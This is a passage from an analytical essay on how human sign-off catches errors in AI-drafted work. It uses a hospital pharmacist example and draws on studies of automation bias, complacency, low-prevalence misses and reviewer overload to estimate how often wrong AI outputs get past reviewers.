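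The THERP formula applies here because it only places q somewhere between N and 1. Swain and Guttmann allow a substitution similar to using u for N when data on checking are missing, but an analyst who does this should record it as an assumption. The formula can't represent negative dependence, where q is below N. Swain and Guttmann leave it out because it is rare in nuclear plants, where people usually cooperate. An AI that errs mainly on orders the pharmacist finds easy would produce negative dependence, so the THERP levels would overstate the risk from that AI.

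The guidelines apply less well to AI sign-off. Similar status and training mean little when one party is a model. Closeness in time and space hardly distinguishes one sign-off step from another, because the reviewer always has the draft in front of them. The questions in *IDHEAS-DEP* about shared procedures and mistaken mental models are more useful, if the analyst also asks about shared records and about what the reviewer can see that the AI did not use. If the analyst has no good answers, the advice to choose the higher level when in doubt leads to high dependence, which means 110 wrong orders.

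The hospital can also work backwards from the error rate it is willing to accept, much as Presley and colleagues use a floor to test a decision. If it can tolerate 50 wrong orders in every 10,000, q must not exceed 25%, which corresponds to an a of about 17%. The hospital would then have to argue in its safety case that dependence is hardly worse than moderate. The mix of easy and hard orders alone already pushes dependence above that level, before the draft influences the pharmacist.

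## Automation bias: how wrong outputs change reviewers' decisions

Without the AI's drafts, the hospital's pharmacist would make errors on 65 of the 200 orders that the AI gets wrong and handle the other 135 correctly. Seeing the wrong draft first may lead the pharmacist to make errors on some of those 135 too, an effect usually called automation bias.

To measure automation bias, researchers have to compare q with the reviewer's unaided error rate on the same cases, not with the overall rate u. For the pharmacist, the unaided rate on those cases is 32.5%, while u is 10%. If the wrong drafts mislead the pharmacist on a third of the 135 orders, 45 more wrong orders pass. That makes 110 in total and a q of 55%, which happens to be the value THERP gives for high dependence.

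### Omission and commission errors

In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the hospital's software fails to flag an allergy and the pharmacist doesn't look for one. In a commission error, a person follows wrong automated advice despite evidence against it, as when the draft gives a full adult dose and the pharmacist approves it even though the record shows that the patient's kidneys are failing.

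The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick produced both kinds of error in the laboratory in the late 1990s. Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that announced events needing a response and some without. Students with the computer missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events. The first figure is q and the second is the unaided rate. The computer also sometimes recommended a wrong action, and students took it even though reliable gauges contradicted the recommendation. In related simulator experiments, professional pilots shut down a healthy engine after a false fire warning.

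Doctors make such errors too. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In another study, erroneous alerts in electronic prescribing software increased prescribing errors overall. The quarter is a value of q, but we don't know how many of those heart traces the clinicians would have misread on their own.

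### Why people miss more when the output is wrong

One explanation, from Skitka and colleagues, is that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or to process all the information they have. A pharmacist who would open the lab results to write an order may not open them to approve one. If the error shows only in the lab results, the pharmacist misses it, and q rises above the unaided rate.

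Anchoring can raise q even when the pharmacist looks. People who start from a suggested value tend to adjust it too little. A pharmacist who would have calculated 20 mg might see 50 mg in the draft and settle on 40 mg. They may also interpret an ambiguous lab result to fit the draft.

Reviewers can also focus on the wrong place. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias in 2010 as problems in how people allocate attention. If the software highlights a drug interaction, the pharmacist may spend all the available time on it and not check the dose. This raises q for errors outside the highlighted area and perhaps lowers it for errors inside.

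Shared responsibility can also reduce a reviewer's effort. A pharmacist working with an AI may treat their own check as a backup, whereas one working alone knows that nobody else will catch a mistake. The AI's accuracy doesn't improve to make up for this. The unaided rate was measured when the pharmacist was the only safeguard, so it doesn't include this loss of effort.

These habits can be sensible most of the time. If 98% of drafts are right, relying on them saves work and lowers s, the error rate on right outputs. But it makes reviewers more likely to err on the other 2%, which are the cases that matter for the claim that wrong orders seldom reach patients.

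### Mammogram readers with and without prompts

Strigini and colleagues' model of the X-ray software required a value for q, but the trial they were using contained too few cancers that the software had missed to estimate it. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*. Thirty had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of these, either marking nothing or marking only the wrong places. Twenty film readers who knew the software from the earlier trial read the cases with the software's output.

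The readers who used the software recalled so few of the cancer cases that the researchers suspected either that the software had influenced them or that the films were unusually difficult. To find out which, the researchers had 19 other readers judge the same cases without the software.

| Cases | Wrong decisions with the software | Wrong decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 cancers with no marks | 79% | 54% |
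| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 47% | 34% |
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 19% | 10% |
| 18 healthy women, no marks | 6% | 12% |
| 12 healthy women, with marks | 8% | 13% |

For the 20 cancers the software missed, q is about 61% and the unaided rate is 43%. Both explanations were therefore partly right: the films were hard, and readers with the software also missed about a third of the cancers that readers without it caught. Six cancers were probably invisible on the films, but excluding them hardly changes the gap for unmarked cancers, which is then 67% against 46%.

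The table shows that readers without the software recalled more women in every category, including healthy women and women whose cancers the software had marked correctly. These readers may just have been more cautious, which weakens the comparison. Alberdi and colleagues could not randomly assign readers to the two studies because they thought of the second only after seeing the results of the first. Still, a general difference in caution doesn't obviously explain why the gap was widest, at 25 points, on films the software had left unmarked.

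Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers either stopped searching an unmarked film too early or noticed something and dismissed it because the software hadn't marked it. The software was designed only to help readers notice things, so readers who dismissed something for lack of a mark were using it for a judgment it wasn't designed to make. Readers also misjudged how well the software was working. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought it had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, though it had missed about twice the usual proportion. Five thought its marks were more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer of them were distracting.

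*How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the software. The original analysis had found no significant average effect. Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader by how well they told cancers from healthy cases without the software, and each cancer by how many readers missed it. On the 45 easier cancers, the 44 less discriminating readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of them with the software. On the 15 harder cancers, the six most discriminating readers recalled 14.5 percentage points fewer with it.

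That is about 32 extra decisions to recall and 13 lost ones. The software had marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers correctly but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, so its failures plausibly misled the best readers where their skill was most useful. The study gives differences in sensitivity for these groups but not a separate q for them. The analysis was also exploratory. The researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the data, and six readers is a small group. Choosing the six best readers by their results without the software would also tend to pick people who had been lucky on those readings, though Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence.

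### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Later experiments often used deliberately wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

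So q was about 80% for the least experienced radiologists and 55% for the most experienced, while s was about a fifth for both groups. Nobody rated the same mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know the unaided rate. Unless the researchers put the wrong suggestions on much harder mammograms, though, most of the gap between q and s must come from the suggestions.

A randomised trial in *JAMA* did measure unaided performance. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians in 13 American states nine written cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right on 73.0% of diagnoses, according to McKnight's Senior Living. A standard AI model raised this by 2.9 percentage points. A systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, which took the error rate from 27.0% to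 38.3%. The 38.3% is an average over the biased model's predictions, so it equals q only if all of them were wrong. If some were right by luck, q was probably higher.

When errors come from a real model, they often occur in cases that reviewers also find hard. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists made each of 5,264 diagnoses both with and without AI support. The AI was wrong in 120 of these, and the pathologists' final diagnosis was right in only 26 of the 120, so q was 78%. That figure overstates automation bias. The final diagnosis matched the AI's mistake in 93 cases, but in 81 of them the pathologist had already been wrong without the AI, and only 12 changed from right to wrong.

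The paper reports those 12 as 0.2% of all observations, which makes the harm sound negligible. A safety case should instead count them as a share of the right diagnoses that the AI's wrong answer could have overturned. Pathologists working alone were right in at most 39 of the 120 cases (120 minus 81), so the AI overturned at least 31% of their right diagnoses. That is close to the third in the mammogram comparison. The numbers are too small to make a third a rule, but it is a defensible value to try in the hospital's calculation. The AI also helped pathologists correct 477 wrong diagnoses, so average accuracy improved a great deal.

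*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a less favourable balance. Medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more or less than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. They switched sides to agree with it in 67 of 560 assessments, and 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The paper reports these 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%. This rate can't serve as q, because the 560 assessments include those in which the AI was right. Time pressure didn't change the rate but appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

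### Wrong advice from language models

Older tools marked a place on an image and left the judgment to the person reading it. A language model proposes a complete diagnosis and explains it in fluent prose, which is much closer to the draft a reviewer sees at a sign-off step. Recent trials also test people who know about the danger of automation bias.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six vignettes and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for the trial in *Trust or Verify?*. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. About 70% of physicians in each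 group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The average diagnostic reasoning score was 73.3% in the group given errors and 84.9% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points.

This average mixes sound and flawed advice, so it understates the effect of the flawed advice. Physicians got the leading diagnosis right in 76.1% of cases in the group whose advice included errors and 90.5% in the group whose advice did not. If the first group did as well as the second on the three cases with sound advice, it was right on only about 62% of the cases with flawed advice, so q would be about 38%. But the trial had no unaided group. The comparison group received correct advice, so the gap is closer to q − s than to the harm relative to working alone.

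*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) came closer to measuring that harm. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors saw in 140 randomly chosen consultations. In the other 120, the AI still produced suggestions, but the doctors couldn't see them. This allows a comparison between consultations where doctors saw the AI's errors and those where they didn't.

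Doctors listed the right diagnosis among their top three more often when the AI was visible, by 12.3 percentage points after adjustment. But when the AI's leading suggestion was wrong, they also ranked that diagnosis first in 29 of 51 consultations with the AI visible and in 19 of 47 with it hidden. The difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). These counts leave out other wrong diagnoses, so they only approximate q and the unaided rate.

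The published figures allow an estimate of how often doctors were right when the AI was wrong. With the AI visible, doctors' first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations and matched a correct AI suggestion in 73 of those, which leaves 6 in which the doctor was right and the AI was wrong. With the AI hidden, doctors were right in 61 consultations and matched a correct AI suggestion in 47, which leaves 14.

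| | AI visible | AI hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis wrong when the AI was wrong | 45 of 51 (88%) | 33 of 47 (70%) |
| First diagnosis wrong when the AI was right | 16 of 89 (18%) | 26 of 73 (36%) |
| First diagnosis wrong overall | 61 of 140 (44%) | 59 of 120 (49%) |

Seeing the AI's output raised the doctors' error rate by about 18 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 18 when it was right. The AI was right in nearly two thirds of consultations, so the average error rate fell. With effects of this size, it would fall as long as the AI was right more than half the time, even though the doctors were worse at catching the AI's mistakes. The counts are small and unadjusted, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the AI. But the table shows why a hospital can't use an average gain as evidence of a low q.

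Evidence from real care is more reassuring, though less direct. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a classifier could barely distinguish physicians' notes from consultations with and without chatbot assistance. The physicians therefore probably weren't copying the chatbot wholesale. However, the comparison covers all consultations, so it doesn't show what physicians did when the chatbot was wrong.

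### Ignoring right advice

People also reject advice that would have helped them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 American physicians worked through diagnostic vignettes with conventional resources, and half of them could also use a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. The model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so access to the model gave physicians about an eighth of the possible gain. Some of the shortfall may come from how the physicians questioned the model rather than from rejecting its advice.

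At a sign-off step, this error shows up in s. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists departed from a model's correct diagnosis in 6% to 25% of cases, depending on how the model presented it. If the pharmacist changed 6% of the correct drafts and every change was a mistake, the pharmacist would spoil 588 orders, almost three times as many as the AI gets wrong.

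Making reviewers more suspicious in general tends to lower q and raise s, so a trial of a countermeasure has to report both.

### Explanations and expertise

The *JAMA* trial found no statistically significant benefit from showing reviewers explanations, which might have helped them spot the biased model's mistakes. The model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with explanations based on the X-ray image.

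Spitzer and colleagues tested written explanations with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, and three others saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone, but they adopted the model's diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it was wrong. Those who saw the list adopted its first item 63.3% of the time when the explanation was correct and 80.0% of the time when it was incorrect.

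Radiologists who saw a single diagnosis with little or no explanation adopted wrong ones only 25.0% to 30.6% of the time, so step-by-step reasoning did no better than a bare answer on this measure. The list seems to have led radiologists to adopt more wrong diagnoses, perhaps because five named options made it feel complete, so its gap with step-by-step reasoning does not show that the reasoning lowers q by more than half. The model also erred on different cases in each format, and it was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the single diagnosis). When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases in which the model was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of the reasoning was no longer significant. A radiologist who rejects a wrong diagnosis may still choose another wrong one, so adoption rates set only a lower limit on q.

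Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions. When laypeople saw a language model's explanations, their accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more than physicians did. But physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own, which is the normal order at a sign-off step.

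Other evidence also suggests that experts resist automation bias better in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested professionals on tasks from their own field. Many of the other nine paid online workers to judge things they had no stake in, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and those workers had good reason to click through quickly.

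This can be reconciled with the finding by Povyakalo and colleagues that the best readers lost the most, because an expert has more right decisions to lose. Suppose a wrong output overturns a third of the decisions that a reviewer would otherwise get right. A reviewer who is right on 90% of those cases when working alone drops to 60%, while one who is right on 30% drops to 20%. The expert loses 30 points and the other reviewer loses 10, but the expert still has half the q (40% against 80%). A hospital that chooses its best pharmacists for sign-off is probably choosing well, but their unaided scores will overstate their performance on wrong outputs by more than other pharmacists' scores would.

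### Accountability and warnings

The evidence that making people answer for their decisions remedies shared responsibility is thin and mixed. In a follow-up experiment in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they had to account for their accuracy or their overall performance. When Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on professional pilots, it had no clear effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not the experiment required it, checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says only that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

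The hospital's signature requirement makes the pharmacist formally responsible for each order. Whether it has the effect that Skitka and colleagues produced depends on what managers ask about. If they ask how many orders the pharmacist cleared in an hour, they are holding the pharmacist accountable for speed.

General warnings don't seem to be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of training and still followed flawed advice. The training may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. A later trial gives some support to more specific warnings. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained physicians judged six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong on three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with an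 accuracy score for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the others.

The traffic light was based on the average rating of three language models from different families, so it gave physicians new evidence about which recommendations to doubt as well as reminding them to be careful. If those models share ChatGPT's blind spots, the light will be green on the errors physicians most need to catch. The planted errors in the trial did not come from ChatGPT's own weaknesses, so they may have been easier for other models to detect. The 7.6-point gain is an average over sound and flawed advice. If all of it came from the flawed half, q fell by about 15 points, but the summary result doesn't separate the two.

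### The Patriot incidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The battery's crew fired, killing both airmen on board. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

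The first incident looks like a commission error, because the crew acted on a wrong classification. The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than identifying false alarms. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust its software.

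But the Tornado's identification transponder had probably failed, and the crew lacked a good link to the wider picture of the airspace. A commission error means following advice despite evidence against it, and this crew had very little such evidence. The missing signal deprived both the computer and the crew of the same information, so some of the blame belongs to that common cause. A more sceptical crew might have held fire, but they would have been risking their lives on a doubt they could not resolve in a minute.

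The task force also pointed out that with so many friendly aircraft and batteries, there were millions of opportunities for a mistake, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. We can't calculate q from the two incidents alone, because that requires a count of every time a Patriot computer misclassified a friendly aircraft, including the times when the crew held fire.

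## How reviewer and model change each other over time

Each value of q so far describes one reviewer working with one model at one time. A hospital that measures q in January may have a different q by December, because working with the AI changes how the pharmacist checks, and the pharmacist's decisions can change the AI. If q rises as the AI improves, patients may gain little or nothing from the improvement.

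### When a better model brings no gain

Suppose q depends on how often the AI errs, and write it as q(p). The share of all orders that are wrong and get past the pharmacist is then

R = p × q(p).

If a new model lowers the error rate from p₁ to p₂, and the miss probability moves from q₁ to q₂ as a result, R falls only if

q₂ / q₁ < p₁ / p₂.

Suppose a better AI cuts the error rate, p, from 2% to 1%. That brings no gain if q doubles. In the hospital, q was 32.5% before adding any automation bias.

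| Per 10,000 orders | Old AI | Better AI, q unchanged | Better AI, q doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| q | 32.5% | 32.5% | 65% |
| Wrong drafts the pharmacist catches | 135 | 67.5 | 35 |
| Wrong orders that pass | 65 | 32.5 | 65 |

The hospital would have trouble telling the last two columns apart. Its log records only the errors that the pharmacist caught, and a fall from 135 to 35 looks even better than a fall from 135 to 67.5. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) makes the same point about institutions in general, whose feedback responds only to the errors they detect.

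A rise in q can offset only so much of a fall in p, because R can't exceed p. Once the AI errs on fewer than 0.65% of orders, fewer than 65 wrong orders pass even if the pharmacist approves everything. If q starts at 55%, as it did when wrong drafts misled the pharmacist, it can't double, so halving p would cut the wrong orders that pass from 110 to at most 100.

The pharmacist's beliefs about the AI also matter. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models workers who misjudge how capable an AI is and set their effort accordingly. If the pharmacist thinks the new AI makes a tenth as many errors as the old one when it really makes half as many, q may rise more than the true improvement justifies.

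A better AI can also let the hospital handle more orders. The expected number of wrong orders that pass is V × p × q, where V is the number of orders. If V rises from 10,000 to 30,000 while p halves to 1% and q stays at 32.5%, then 97.5 wrong orders pass, 1.5 times as many as before. The hospital may still think this worthwhile if the extra patients would otherwise have gone untreated, since the risk per order has halved. But a safety case that limits harmful events per year can't rely on the risk per order alone.

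### Few errors seen, less checking

The pharmacist finds a mistake in about one draft in 74 with the old AI, but only one in 148 with the better AI when checking equally carefully. Because checking seldom finds a mistake, the pharmacist checks less.

Psychologists call this complacency. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* defines it as checking an automated system less often than one should while monitoring it, and performing worse as a result. In an experiment the paper describes, people caught more of the automation's failures when it failed more often, as we would expect if q rises as p falls. But even with unreliable automation, they caught fewer errors than people who did the task by hand.

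An experiment with recruiters suggests that the effect can be large enough to reverse the benefit of a better model. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications by the applicants' mathematical ability. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's account of the experiment, in which recruiters with a high-quality AI became careless and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. This account is second-hand and concerns overall decision quality rather than q.

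Attention can fade within a single shift. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours, so even a pharmacist who wants to check everything will eventually lose focus. Trust seems to respond more slowly to what the automation does. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, the automation's initial reliability affected people's trust in it, but their trust didn't follow later changes.

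Slow adjustment is dangerous when a model gets worse. Suppose q has risen to 65% with the better AI, and then a faulty update raises p from 1% back to 2%. Until the pharmacist notices, 130 wrong orders pass in every 10,000, twice as many as with the original AI.

Economists describe a version of this loop that can occur without anyone being careless. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational manager might respond by delaying the AI, dropping the human check, or choosing a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

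Suppose the pharmacist values the effort of a thorough check at $1, and the check raises the chance of catching a wrong draft by 50 percentage points. If 2% of drafts are wrong (p = 2%), checking corrects 1 order in 100, so a bonus for each right order must be at least $100 to make the check worth the effort. At p = 1%, it must be at least $200. The hospital would also have to pay this bonus on nearly every order, because nearly every order is right whether or not anyone checks.

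Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that this holds for every payment that is linear in the number of correct outputs. To keep effort above a given level, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Nonlinear payment rules that depend only on accuracy can't avoid the problem altogether, but the minimum the proof gives for them grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p for a risk-neutral reviewer. Lowering p from 2% to 1% then raises the minimum by about 18% instead of doubling it.

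The proof assumes that pay is never negative and that reviewers care only about pay and effort. But a pharmacist could lose their licence over a fatal mistake, a threat that costs the hospital nothing per order, and most pharmacists presumably want to protect patients. These motives make the calculations above look too pessimistic. But the motives still weaken as p falls, because each check is less likely to prevent harm. Yin and colleagues plant errors and pay a bonus for catching them, so the reward for attention no longer depends on how often the AI errs.

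### Errors too rare to find

People also miss rare things when there is no AI to trust. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools among other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

Experts also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The trade-press report *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested specialists on the same cancers in two settings. The specialists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a setting where it was common. Because the cancers were the same, their difficulty can't explain the difference.

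The effect is strongest for extremely rare targets. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players look for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even if 2% of drafts are wrong, a particular kind of error may be far rarer. The wrongly recorded weights in the earlier example affected 20 orders in 10,000, or 0.2%.

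*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People could tell targets from other items about as well as when targets were common, but they needed much stronger evidence before reporting one, a shift of 1.8 standard deviations. The true shift may be smaller, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign of publication bias.

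A pharmacist who behaved like this would object less often, so q would rise and s, the error rate on correct drafts, would fall. The hospital might welcome the change at first, since fewer correct orders would come back for rewriting.

It's less clear how much of this would happen between p = 2% and p = 1%. In the analysis by Caruso and colleagues, the shift grew by about 0.05 standard deviations for each percentage point difference in how common the targets were. On that estimate, going from 2% to 1% would hardly matter. However, few of the experiments went below 1%, where the drop appears steepest in the game results. The shifts were also larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Pharmacists seldom get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory results may overstate the effect on sign-off. The effect can still be large in real work, as it was for the specialists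 in the clinic.

This loop acts quickly and is hard to stop. In one series of experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), people had just 50 practice trials to get used to how rare the targets were. The paper lists remedies that failed to remove the effect, including making people wait before answering, filming them, and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave mixed results. Adding known targets to the work helped, but mainly with finding targets that resembled them.

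Some of these misses may just be slips. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who nearly always give the same answer can get into the habit of giving it too fast. A pharmacist who has clicked "approve" fifty times in a row may click it again a moment before noticing that the dose is wrong. If so, giving pharmacists a short time to withdraw an approval would save some patients with little downside, though it wouldn't help with errors they never notice.

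### More output for each reviewer

AI can produce work faster than people can read it. Naito's condition for proper review is V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the time needed to review one, and C is the reviewers' total time. If a pharmacist needs two minutes per order, reviewing 10,000 orders takes about 333 hours. Reviewing 30,000 orders in the same time leaves 40 seconds for each.

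The pharmacist could check every order badly, or check a third of them properly and approve the rest unread. In the second case, q is a third of 32.5% plus two thirds of 100%, or 77.5%. At p = 1%, about 233 of the 300 wrong drafts then take effect, compared with 65 before the hospital had the better AI.

Software companies are already dealing with a similar problem. Programmers submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reviews before they merge into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

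| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 or end of study |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 (2.09 times) |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |

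The company's total output rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests, which were also longer. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approvals without comments roughly doubled.

If faulty changes skipped human review as often as other changes did, human reviewers saw at most 89% of them at the start and at most 68% by the end. The minimum q for the human check therefore rose from 11% to 32%, before counting faulty changes that reviewers saw but missed.

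Yet the merge rate stayed nearly flat, and so did the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier one). A flat merge rate is weak evidence of quality, because reviewers who approved everything would also keep it high. Reverts are better evidence, since they come after the merge. But a fault leads to a revert only if the author makes a mistake (probability p), the review misses it (probability q) and somebody notices it later, so the revert rate depends on p × q × the chance of noticing. It could stay flat because p halved while q doubled, or because more faults got through and fewer people read the code closely enough to find them.

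The share of changes that were reverted stayed flat while the total number of changes grew, so the number of reverts rose too. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier number. They conclude only that quality did not drop suddenly, and acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The finding is still useful, because anyone who thought only human review kept the software working would have expected a visible collapse. The AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, but the study can't separate their effect from everything else that changed.

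Other data suggest that review declines unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, mostly AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 points lower. This gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. AI agents were not yet in use in early 2024, so AI doesn't explain all of their low rate.

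In the open-source projects studied in *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests by a person working with an AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Changes made by an AI alone got more attention. People may scrutinise an AI's work less once a human colleague has put their name to it.

None of these studies measured q directly. Patent offices offer a closer parallel, because granting a patent that should have been refused is much like passing a wrong order. Naito cites evidence that when a promotion leaves examiners with fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid.

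The speed of this loop depends on how fast output grows, and hiring reviewers slows it only temporarily. Naito calculates that if reviewing work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by 2.6 years. Limiting how much work enters review has a more lasting effect. Naito's argument covers places where anyone can submit work, such as patent offices and courts. Naito excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff because the number of patients limits the volume. A hospital is more likely to create the overload itself, by deciding that one pharmacist with an AI can cover three wards.

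### Skills that reviewers stop using

Pharmacists check orders less carefully when their attention drops or they have less time. Losing skill limits what they can recognise, even when they check carefully. A pharmacist who once wrote dozens of difficult orders a week and now only approves them may slowly forget how to write one.

Suppose the unaided error rate on hard orders rises from 55% to 70% as a result, while the rate on easy orders stays at 5%. The old AI produced 110 wrong drafts on hard orders and 90 on easy ones, so about 82 wrong orders would pass instead of 65. Nobody would notice in ordinary work, because 98% of drafts are right.

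Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, use a model to show that more AI assistance can lower performance when it affects how people develop their skills. In MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?*, Christian Catalini similarly warns that companies that automate entry-level work may cut off the supply of future experts, whom they will still need to check the AI. A hospital could have excellent reviewers for ten years and then have to replace them with people who have never written a difficult order.

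These arguments rest on stated assumptions, not on measurements of reviewers who lost their skills. But skill loss still matters because it is slow to reverse. A warning or a quieter shift can restore a reviewer's attention the same day, whereas a pharmacist who has forgotten how to dose a transplant patient needs retraining. Skill loss also leaves the hospital less able to manage without the AI, which it may one day have to do. Regular practice without the AI should slow the loss, and measuring reviewers' unaided error rate every year would reveal it.

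### Approvals as training data

If the hospital's signed orders are used as training data, the 65 wrong orders that got through will be labeled as right, even though a qualified person approved or corrected every order.

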